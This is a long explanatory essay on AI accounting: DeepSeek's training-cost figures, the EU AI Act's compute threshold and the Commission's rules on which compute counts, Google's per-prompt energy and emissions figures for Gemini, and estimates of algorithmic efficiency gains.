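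The $294,000 cost published for R1 in September 2025 covered only the additional training that turned V3's base model into R1. The total for V3 was about 19 times as much. The R1 figure led to more confusion when CTV News reported that it was much lower than the figures for American rivals, and heise online's *Deepseek-R1* called it "significantly lower than previous estimates".

ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the figure with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. It concluded that the new paper had apparently demolished his claim, though it also mentioned the $6 million for the base model. Even together, the two sums would be weak evidence about a forecast for much larger future models.

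Other outlets were more careful. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also said the figure excluded V3 and reported that outside estimates for V3 ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Such a wide range suggests that the estimates did not all include the same costs.

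DeepSeek's wording was accurate. The company gave the hours for each stage, stated that the $2 price was an assumption, and, immediately after the total, listed the research it had excluded. Reporting only the final training run was permitted and common. DeepSeek also disclosed R1's role as a teacher, although its list of exclusions did not mention it.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* could have placed the caveat more prominently. Its abstract gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3's "full training", but the exclusions appear only in the introduction. Someone who read only the abstract could easily have thought the figure covered everything DeepSeek did to create the model.

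Casper and colleagues would require developers to publish itemised accounts that an auditor could check. For V3, this might have meant adding rows to the cost table for the teacher model and for experiments. Readers would have been less likely to mistake the final run for the whole project. But the experiments row would have been much harder to check than the pre-training row, because outsiders can compare the pre-training hours with a model they can download, while most experiments leave no public model.

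## The EU's 10^25 threshold: deciding which computation belongs to a model

DeepSeek could choose what to include in V3's total because no law specified what to count. The European Union has since had to be more specific, because its AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025 the European Commission published a rule for which operations count toward a model's total. The rule settles many cases but leaves out some very large items, and a developer near the threshold can still change its total noticeably without recording anything false.

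### What the AI Act counts

Article 51 of the Act uses compute as a stand-in for capability. It classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These capabilities are hard to judge before the model exists, so the Article presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds the threshold.

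The presumption can be wrong, and the Act gives developers and the Commission ways to correct it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is unusually weak for its compute, though its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, which makes it subject to the extra duties. But the Commission has to notice such a model itself, whereas a developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks.

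Article 51 doesn't specify which computation "cumulative" covers. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, includes computation from everything a developer does before release with the aim of making the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model).

When legislators drafted the Act, exactly which computation counted made little difference to the total. Pre-training then accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to an essay by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers have since put much more compute into other stages and into models that help train other models, so the total now depends more on which computation is counted.

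### The Commission's list

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out which compute to count. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The future tense matters because developers must make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins.

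The total includes every operation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, in pre-training or later. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer throws away. If a developer merges existing models or starts from the parameters of one, the compute that trained those parameters counts too. The Commission was stricter here than Erben and colleagues, who had suggested counting only the largest component of some combined models.

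The annex then lists compute that developers may leave out:

- training a teacher model for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training
- recomputation to save memory
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", including failed experiments in generating data

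The Commission explains some of these exclusions. It leaves out public synthetic data, for example, because that data may be indistinguishable from other data on the internet. It gives no reason for leaving out teacher models, although training them can use more compute than everything else on the list.

That exclusion covers only the teacher's own training. If the teacher generates private training text for the new model, the compute used to generate it counts toward the new model's total as synthetic data generation. The developer of a model like DeepSeek's V3 would therefore count the compute used to generate the teacher's solutions, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

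Computation used on a model after its release also counts. The guidelines treat everything the developer does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life, so later training could take the model over the threshold.

### Three other places to draw the line

The Commission had an industry proposal to work from, the Frontier Model Forum's May 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It recommended leaving out recomputation. It also recommended leaving out discarded branches, which are versions of a model that a developer trains and then abandons, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". It allowed approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. It didn't address synthetic data or teacher models.

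Both exclusions follow from using compute as a proxy for capability. An operation that contributed nothing to the model shouldn't make it look more capable. But a discarded branch can contribute indirectly, if engineers learned from its failure which version to keep.

Erben and colleagues count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

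Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the computation. They include the search because the moves came from the program's own current level of play and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

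They treat most synthetic data differently and would leave out the compute used to generate it. A developer can store this data, reuse it for several models or sell it, just as it could with human writing, and it is hard to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting this compute. They would also leave out the compute used on discarded branches, because they think such experiments advance the field in general more than they improve one model.

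Erben and colleagues also propose that developers need not track small items in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total. They chose 20% because two honest estimates of the same run often differ from their average by that much. A regulator could still ask for the details, and sometimes should, because a small item can greatly improve a model. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. With the additional training and more computation for each answer, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%.

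Casper and colleagues worry mainly that a narrow definition would encourage developers to move work into whatever it exempts. The first of their seven principles is that developers must count everything, and it covers technical costs as well as compute.

Developers could leave out free, openly available resources that others made. They could also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The remaining principles would allow reasonable estimates, require itemised accounts, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and require regular updates to the rules. Separate thresholds would help because a developer can trade cost for compute, for example by paying more for human-written training data to avoid the large amount of compute needed to generate it by machine.

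Safety work often makes a model more useful too, so a developer could use the safety exemption to exclude ordinary improvements by describing them as safety work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and would require a justification that an auditor can examine, but the auditor would still have to judge what the work was for.

### Can developers isolate synthetic data?

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop its requirement to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mixture, and that the compute behind the portions they do use is "technically infeasible to isolate".

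The final annex partly avoids this problem, because it counts discarded samples along with the ones the developer used. The developer doesn't need to trace each surviving sentence. It needs a record of the job that generated the data, or a rough calculation. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens performs

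2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Outsiders can sometimes make a similar estimate. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for the model phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training it, though phi-4 relied unusually heavily on such data.

The objection is stronger when the developer did not run the generating model itself. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model answers, drew on 17 models, and Erben and colleagues point out that many were closed models whose compute nobody had disclosed. The exemption for public data would cover UltraFeedback, but a company that privately buys answers from several closed models would have to guess the compute. The annex also doesn't say what to do when a private dataset helps train three models, whether to count the full amount of compute toward each model or divide it among them.

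### One model, several totals

Suppose a company trains a model and keeps perfect records of every computation it ran. The amounts below are invented and given in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10. The synthetic data is private and reusable, and the company trained the teacher model itself.

| Activity | Compute | Commission | Forum | Erben and colleagues | Count everything |
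|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private synthetic data | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Discarded branches | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Project experiments | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Training the teacher model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 37.5 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 37.5 |

Based on the same unaltered logs, the model's total is just below the threshold under the Commission's rule and nearly four times the threshold if all the computation is counted.

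Some of the table's entries are uncertain. The Forum's guidance doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, and its total of 7 assumes that a company may therefore omit them. The total for Erben and colleagues assumes that they would treat recomputation as the Forum does, since they built on its guidance. Their total would rise to 9 if the model had generated the synthetic data from its own current state during training, as AlphaGo Zero did. Under their 20% rule, the company might not need to itemise the reinforcement learning and could report 6.

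Casper and colleagues would remove the 20 if another company had made the teacher and released it openly, leaving 17.5. They would also exempt experiments that served only to reduce risks.

The Commission's total of 9 units depends on several judgements. The annex counts rejected samples but not failed experiments in generating data, and the two aren't always easy to tell apart. Suppose the company spent 1.5 of the 2 units on batches of text that it later dropped. The total stays at 9 if the company treats those batches as rejected samples, but falls to 7.5 if it treats them as failed experiments.

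Publishing the synthetic data could remove the whole 2 units, because the annex exempts publicly accessible data without specifying who must have published it. Casper and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggest that regulators might still count a resource if the same developer released it in the roughly six months before starting work on the model.

The teacher's 20 units account for most of the gap between 9 and 37.5, and either leaving them out or counting them can mislead. A student model can inherit much of what its teacher learned. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A total of 9 therefore probably makes the student in the example look less capable than it is. But adding all 20 units could make it look more capable than the teacher, and if the company trained five students, the same 20 units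 would appear in all five totals.

A teacher with 20 units would be well over the threshold on its own if the company sold it. If the company only used it internally, it might not be covered either, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, calls this treatment of unreleased models a structural gap in the law. The Commission could still designate the student based on its capabilities.

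### How far "contributed" resembles a baseline

The annex requires a judgement about whether some computation contributed to a model's capabilities, meaning that the model would have been worse without it. Nobody retrains the model without that computation to check. Pre-training obviously contributed, but it is less clear whether the project experiments did. The Commission exempts research whose benefits reached the model only through what people learned from it, even if those benefits were large, so it can exempt the experiments without claiming that they made no difference.

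This distinction could become harder to apply if a software agent runs the experiments, compares the results and changes the training recipe without anyone reading the results. No human would have learnt a lesson, so on a literal reading the 4 units might count, and the total would be 13.

The annex's reasoning about synthetic data is also causal. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because generating them was "necessary to create the selected 10". Strictly speaking, this is wrong if the model generated each sample independently, because the 10 would have existed without the other 90. But the developer needed the other 90 to know which 10 were best.

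That argument applies equally to discarded branches, which the annex doesn't name. If the company trained four versions of its model and a program automatically kept the one with the highest score, the other three were as necessary to the choice as the 90 rejected samples. Counting them would raise the total from 9 to 12. If engineers instead studied the failed versions and used what they learned to design the final one, the exemption for human lessons would seem to apply, and the total would stay at 9.

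These questions resemble those that offset developers answer, but a wrong answer has more limited consequences. In the compute example, the company only has to decide whether to count the discarded branches. They used 3 units, according to the company's records, so a wrong decision changes the total by 3. An auditor who disagrees can recalculate the total in a minute if the company has listed the branches separately.

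A rule that counted each activity in proportion to how much it improved the model could resemble an offset baseline much more closely. Erben and colleagues considered how this might work for auxiliary models. They concluded that measuring how much of the improvement came from the auxiliary model's training would be very difficult, and that there is no reliable way to convert an improvement into a number of operations. None of the four approaches in the table counts activities this way.

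The Commission's rule resembles California's forest offsets more than REDD+. California fixed the key number in the baseline, and the owners whose forests happened to suit it gained most. The Commission has likewise fixed most of the boundary around the compute that counts, so a developer gains if its work happens to fall outside that boundary. The developer can also rearrange the work, for example by putting more compute into a teacher model and less into the student. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition will encourage designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

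A company that trains a large teacher to keep a student's compute total low still has to pay for the teacher, so it would probably do this only if distillation made sense anyway. Many developers already use distillation because small models are cheaper to run, so heavy use of teacher models is weak evidence that a company is avoiding the rules.

### A margin that spans the threshold

The Commission allows a margin of error of 30% of the figure the developer reports. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total can be between 6.3 × 10^24 and 11.7 × 10^24 within that margin, so the model could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 14.3 × 10^24.

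The margin is sensible because a developer can't know before training starts exactly how long the reinforcement learning will last or how much synthetic data it will reject. Unlike an offset baseline, the developer's forecast can be compared with a measurement once the training is done. Under the guidelines, a developer whose first estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the total crosses it.

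However, the margin also applies to the choice of method. Suppose the company calculates 9 from the model's design and 11 from its chip records. The second figure is 22% higher, so the company could reasonably believe that 9 is accurate enough. The guidelines require notification when the estimated value meets the threshold, but they don't explicitly require it when only the top of the developer's range does, so a company that prefers not to notify can use the 9.

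Erben and colleagues had recommended removing this choice by requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean. Here the mean is √(9 × 11) ≈ 9.95, still barely below the threshold, but the regulator would see both numbers and could ask why they differ.

A developer that notifies must give its total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it reached that figure. Under the guidelines, developers should also document their assumptions and uncertainties. This should make it fairly easy to see whether a company counted its rejected samples. It is less likely to help with a company that calculated a total of 9 × 10^24 and sent no notification, unless the Commission asks for its documentation.

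A higher threshold would also remove many of these disputes for current models of this size, though the same disputes would arise over larger models. Both Erben and colleagues and the industry submission recommended 10^26 FLOP, or 100 units in the example, mainly because they thought 10^25 would cover too many models. Even with everything counted, the example's total of 37.5 units would be well below that threshold.

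### Definitions in California and New York

American state laws already use the higher number. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, recomputation or experiments. On a plain reading, the total for the model in the example would be 7.

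New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model had to pass both tests, whereas Casper and colleagues want either one to be enough. The bill also covered a model distilled from such a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The distilled model qualified through its connection to the frontier model, so nobody had to decide how much of the frontier model's compute to add to its total. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

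### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's annex seems to be unchanged since July 2025. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, listed no revision as of April 2026. The guidelines allow for revision whenever experience or new technology makes it necessary, and according to the annex, the list of exclusions may change.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler,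 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. 虎嗅网 reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

So far the Commission seems to have focused on dangerous behaviour rather than compute totals. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No public dispute over a compute total appears to have arisen. This is unsurprising for the largest developers, whose leading models may be so far above 10^25 that their duties would be the same whichever computation was counted. Hard cases are more likely to involve smaller companies or distilled models, which attract less attention.

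Checking those cases would take staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, writes that the AI Office often has to work with definitions that companies have partly set themselves. She is mainly concerned with safety testing, but a company deciding which of its experiments "failed" is in a similar position.

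The Commission also has no independent measurement of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, like the United States and Britain, relies on the figures that companies report. Cloud companies' billing records could already provide a partial check. Chips that securely record how many operations they perform would make it harder to hide a training run, but they need more research. In the worked example, such chips would confirm that the company used 37.5 units, but not which 9 of them count.

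The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool. It may be more useful than more accurate metering in disputes about which computation counts toward a model, because an employee may know whether a discarded batch was really a failed experiment.

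## Google's energy figure for a Gemini prompt: from meter reading to climate claim

Rules about what to count also matter once a model is in use. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds. It put the resulting emissions at 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. The energy figure comes from power readings in Google's data centres, although Google had to decide how to divide the electricity among prompts. The emissions figure also depends on how much credit Google gets for buying clean energy.

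### What the meters recorded

A machine that answers prompts contains several AI chips and a host computer, whose ordinary processors and memory keep the chips supplied with work. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, describe how Google measured these machines at their power supplies while they served Gemini. The company identified every language model behind the app, including those that only rank answers or route prompts, and matched each to the machines assigned to it. For each model, the calculation is

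energy per prompt = (power × hours assigned × PUE, summed over machines) / number of prompts

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and other overhead add about 9%. The hours assigned include time when machines sit idle in case demand jumps or other machines fail.

The paper also gives a second figure with a narrower boundary, to match the method of earlier studies that tested a busy chip on its own. The table shows both figures in watt-hours per prompt for May 2025.

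| Component | Wide boundary, all data centres | Narrow boundary, most efficient data centres |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | not counted |
| Idle reserve machines | 0.02 | not counted |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | not counted |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Google could have published either total without altering a reading. Of the 0.14 difference between them, 0.10 comes from counting only the chips, and the other 0.04 comes from sampling only the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt.

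Google Cloud called the lower figure "an optimistic scenario at best", and the company used 0.24 watt-hours as its headline figure. That was the more honest choice, though Google gave up little by making it, since 0.24 was still well below many earlier estimates. A 2023 estimate for a ChatGPT prompt was around 3 watt-hours.

Even Google's wide boundary excludes users' devices and outside networks, because Google doesn't control them, and the networks inside its data centres, because it considers their energy use negligible for text prompts. The Decoder objects that internal networks may matter more for long prompts or prompts with images. Google also left the energy used to train Gemini for a later study.

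### Dividing the electricity among prompts

No meter can measure the energy of a single prompt, because a chip usually works on many at once. Google therefore divides each model's total energy equally among its prompts. A request for a synonym gets the same share as a request for a long essay if the same model answers both.

It is harder to decide how to divide the idle machines' energy among prompts. Google keeps these machines partly for surges in traffic, so one could assign their electricity only to prompts sent at busy times. Google divides it among all prompts. Both methods account for the same total, and better meters wouldn't show which is fairer.

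To find the median, Google ranks the models by energy per prompt and adds up their prompts, starting with the model that uses the least, until it reaches half of all prompts. The 0.24 watt-hours it reports is the average for the model at that point, not a measurement of the middle prompt.

Suppose a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 watt-hours each, a medium one answers 30% at 0.5, and a large one answers 10% at 5. The median is 0.2 watt-hours, but the mean is 0.77. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about three-quarters of the electricity.

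Google chose the median because a few prompts, with very long texts or on underused machines, can pull the mean far above the energy use of a typical prompt. The median is useful to someone who wonders about the effect of one question, but it doesn't show how much electricity Gemini uses overall. AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) criticises the lack of any total and notes that Google doesn't say how long the median prompt or its answer is. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, considers the median pragmatic but asks for percentiles and figures per token, which would answer much of this criticism.

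OpenAI had disclosed less. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT prompt used about 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining what the figure included. Because Altman gave an average and Google a median, the two figures don't show that Gemini was 30% more efficient.

### What fell 33-fold

Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies an earlier figure of about 8 watt-hours. They attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which multiply to about 32, nearly the whole reduction. The paper also lists Google's custom chips among the reasons for the company's efficiency but gives them no separate factor, so any gain from newer hardware that year was either small or included in the factor of 23.

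Google ran the older system and metered it, so neither end of this comparison is hypothetical. But a fall in energy per prompt measures efficiency only if the prompts require the same work. The figure can be split into three terms:

energy per prompt = energy per operation × operations per token × tokens per prompt

Better chips and busier machines reduce the first term. Changes to the model, such as a switch to a mixture-of-experts design, can reduce the second. The third falls if users ask for less or the assistant gives shorter answers, which saves energy without making the system more efficient.

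The quality of the answers must not fall either. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* states that responses improved over the year. A stronger test would be to give the same prompts to the 2024 and 2025 systems and compare their energy use and answers.

Some energy use may also have moved outside what the figure measures. Google credits part of its progress to distillation, which it uses to make smaller models such as Gemini Flash from larger teacher models. The per-prompt figure leaves out the energy used to train those teachers, just as the EU's rule leaves out the compute used to train teacher models.

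Using a median could also exaggerate the fall. In the example above, suppose that a year earlier the small and medium models had each answered 45% of prompts. The median would then have been 0.5 watt-hours. It has since fallen by 60% and the mean by less than 6%, although none of the models has become more efficient. Sending more questions to a small model is a real saving if it answers them equally well, but here the median makes the saving look ten times larger. Google's 33-fold fall may include a similar jump in the median from one model's figure to another's.

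### From watt-hours to grams

To estimate emissions, Google multiplied the energy by an emission factor, the grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes some of the most widely used rules for reporting corporate emissions, has two methods for setting this factor. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains both ("Scope 2" means emissions from purchased energy). The location-based method uses the average for the grids where a company operates. The market-based method is based on the electricity the company chooses to buy, so a company on a coal-heavy grid can report very low emissions if it buys enough wind power.

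For 2024, Google's location-based emissions factor was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. The company deducted 251 grams for its clean energy purchases, which left a market-based factor of 94. It published emissions per prompt only by the market-based method, but the paper includes both factors, so anyone can calculate the location-based figure.

| | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from electricity, per prompt | 0.083 g | 0.023 g |
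| Including hardware manufacture and other sources | 0.093 g | 0.033 g |
| Fall since May 2024 | 35-fold | 44-fold |

For the same energy reading, the location-based total is nearly three times the market-based one. It also fell less over the year, because Google's grids became only slightly cleaner (from 366 grams to 345), while its market-based factor dropped from 135 to 94.

AI Singapore and The Decoder both criticise Google for reporting only the market-based result. Google says it follows the Protocol's standards, which credit companies for buying carbon-free energy. The criticism is fair, but AI Singapore goes too far in treating location-based data as a company's actual emissions. The location-based method uses the grid's average emissions. If an extra prompt makes a gas plant run slightly harder, the additional emissions may differ a good deal from that average.

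Mistral, a French AI developer, had reported 1.14 grams for a typical 400-token answer in a life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model. That is about 35 times Google's market-based figure but only 12 times its location-based one. The remaining gap could reflect different models, longer answers or a wider boundary, so it is weak evidence of which company runs its chips more efficiently.

### Whether the clean power was additional

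A company can lower its market-based emissions by buying renewable energy certificates. A wind farm or dam receives one for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. The buyer then counts a megawatt-hour of its own consumption as renewable. If the certificate came from an old dam that would have run anyway, the purchase lowers the buyer's reported emissions without reducing total emissions.

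The market-based figure can still be correct as a record of who paid for which electricity, provided no one else claims the same megawatt-hour. If a company presents the figure as a reduction, it also needs a baseline estimate of how much clean power there would have been without the purchase, which the meters in Google's data centres can't measure. Elsworth and colleagues present it as a reduction when they credit clean energy purchases with part of the 44-fold fall.

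Bjørn and colleagues, in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), studied how much this mattered at 115 companies whose climate goals had been certified by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a partnership that checks such goals against the Paris Agreement. Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions* attributes most of the fall in the companies' reported Scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019 to certificates. Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops* puts the real fall closer to 10%. Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports that 42% of the pledged Scope 2 cuts would not be real if companies continued in the same way.

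These estimates assume that buying certificates is unlikely to cut emissions. That assumption is reasonable when the certificates are cheap and come from existing plants, but some purchases may have helped a new project go ahead, and nobody can observe which ones did.

The result doesn't transfer directly to Google. A buyer that signs a long contract before a wind farm exists can help the developer borrow the money to build it, which makes it more plausible that the contract affects generation. Even then, another company might have signed instead. Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* reports that demand from data centre companies has pushed up the price of such contracts. If several buyers want the same wind farm, each has a weaker claim that it depended on their money, although higher prices may also lead developers to build more.

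Stricter rules would change how well many companies appear to be doing. According to *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025), a few would look better because they had replaced doubtful certificates with valid ones.

### Matching electricity by the hour

The clean power a company buys can also be generated at a different time from the power it uses. Companies can currently match the two over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 1 megawatt-hour every hour, and its owner buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 3 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day. Both totals are 24 megawatt-hours a day, so the owner can claim 100% solar power. If the two were matched hour by hour, the share would be 33%, because the farm produces nothing for the other 16 hours.

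In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed that large organisations match their electricity purchases to their consumption hour by hour, and that the electricity come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the buyer. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that of the 909 respondents who rated hourly matching, 22% supported it and 70% gave it low support or none. Among companies, 12% supported it and 82% gave it low support or none. Data and software providers were the most favourable large group, with 81% in support, but there were only 21 of them and they might sell the tools that companies would need.

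Supporters mainly wanted to stop companies from claiming to use solar power at night. Opponents worried about cost and thought many companies would stop buying clean energy if the rules were too demanding. Both concerns could be justified, because a strict rule might make each purchase more useful but reduce the number of purchases. Its net effect on emissions can't be measured in advance, only forecast.

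Hourly matching also wouldn't make a purchase additional, since a company could match its electricity use at night with power from an old dam. Some respondents therefore wanted to limit claims to newer projects, but the proposal didn't.

In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's board looked for a way to accommodate both sides. In an informal poll, a supermajority backed developing two market-based metrics, each with its own requirements and permitted claims (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). The board has not yet decided whether companies would have to report both, and it left the details to a working group.

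Some organisations have moved ahead of the Protocol. The SBTi made hourly matching optional for now, Trellis reported in August. But large electricity users will have to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Google already tracks its clean energy hourly with more detailed certificates, as *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes.

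The GHG Protocol expects to publish a draft of its combined corporate standard for consultation in the second quarter of 2027. Terrascope, which sells carbon accounting software, says the target for the final version is the end of 2028. Until then, the current standards apply, and companies can still match their electricity annually.

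## Compute saved by better algorithms: a baseline nobody ran

Google measured energy per prompt both before and after its 33-fold reduction, but claims about training efficiency often include only one of the two measurements. When a developer says that a new method "saves five times the compute", it has usually trained a large model with the new method and estimated how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. Like a forest project's baseline, that estimate describes something that didn't happen, and it usually comes from whoever is claiming the saving.

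### Estimating the missing run

The standard measure of such a saving is the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it by comparing two training methods that reach the same performance:

gain = compute the old method would have needed / compute the new method used

The developer has records of the compute it used. For the old method it normally relies on a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates a model's loss to its training compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Part of it is irreducible, because nobody can predict every next word, and the rest tends to fall as a power of compute:

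reducible loss = K × C^(−α)

where C is compute, and K and α are constants that depend on the training recipe. The developer trains several small models with the old recipe, fits a curve to their losses, and extends the curve until it reaches the new model's loss.

Suppose the old recipe has a reducible loss of 1.0 at 10^23 FLOP, and nobody has used it for a larger run. The new recipe reaches 0.75 at 10^25 FLOP. The old recipe would have needed 10^23 × (1/0.75)^(1/α) FLOP to match it, so the claimed saving depends on α, the old recipe's scaling exponent.

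| α for the old recipe | Compute the old recipe would have needed | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 times |
| 0.05 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 times |
| 0.055 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 times |
| 0.0625 | 1.0 × 10^25 | none |

If the developer's best estimate is 0.05, lowering it by a tenth almost doubles the saving. Raising it by a quarter eliminates the saving, because the old recipe would then have done just as well with the same compute.

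The answer is this sensitive because the curve is nearly flat. At α = 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 11%, so a small gap in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. At 10^22 FLOP, where the developer might have data, the curves for α = 0.045 and α = 0.055 are about 2% apart.

A forest project can't lose more trees than it has, which limits its baseline, but there is no limit on the compute an old method might need to match a new model. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the new model's performance, no amount of compute would be enough, and the gain from the better algorithm has no defined value.

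### From 44-fold to sixfold a year

Researchers can avoid extrapolation by fixing performance at a level the old method reached. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They compared training runs that had both taken place, and found that by 2019 researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less compute.

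They thought 44 might greatly understate progress, since it leaves out the advances that made new abilities possible. But they also warned that estimating how much compute an old method would have needed to match a much better model can produce "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning".

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used statistics instead in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a model to hundreds of published results and attributed the improvement that growth in compute could not explain to better algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given performance halving roughly every eight months.

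A leftover like this also includes any errors in the other terms. Developers tended to use newer algorithms in bigger runs, so it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of scale. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with test scores. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then modelled each model's capability as

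capability = k × log(training compute) + b

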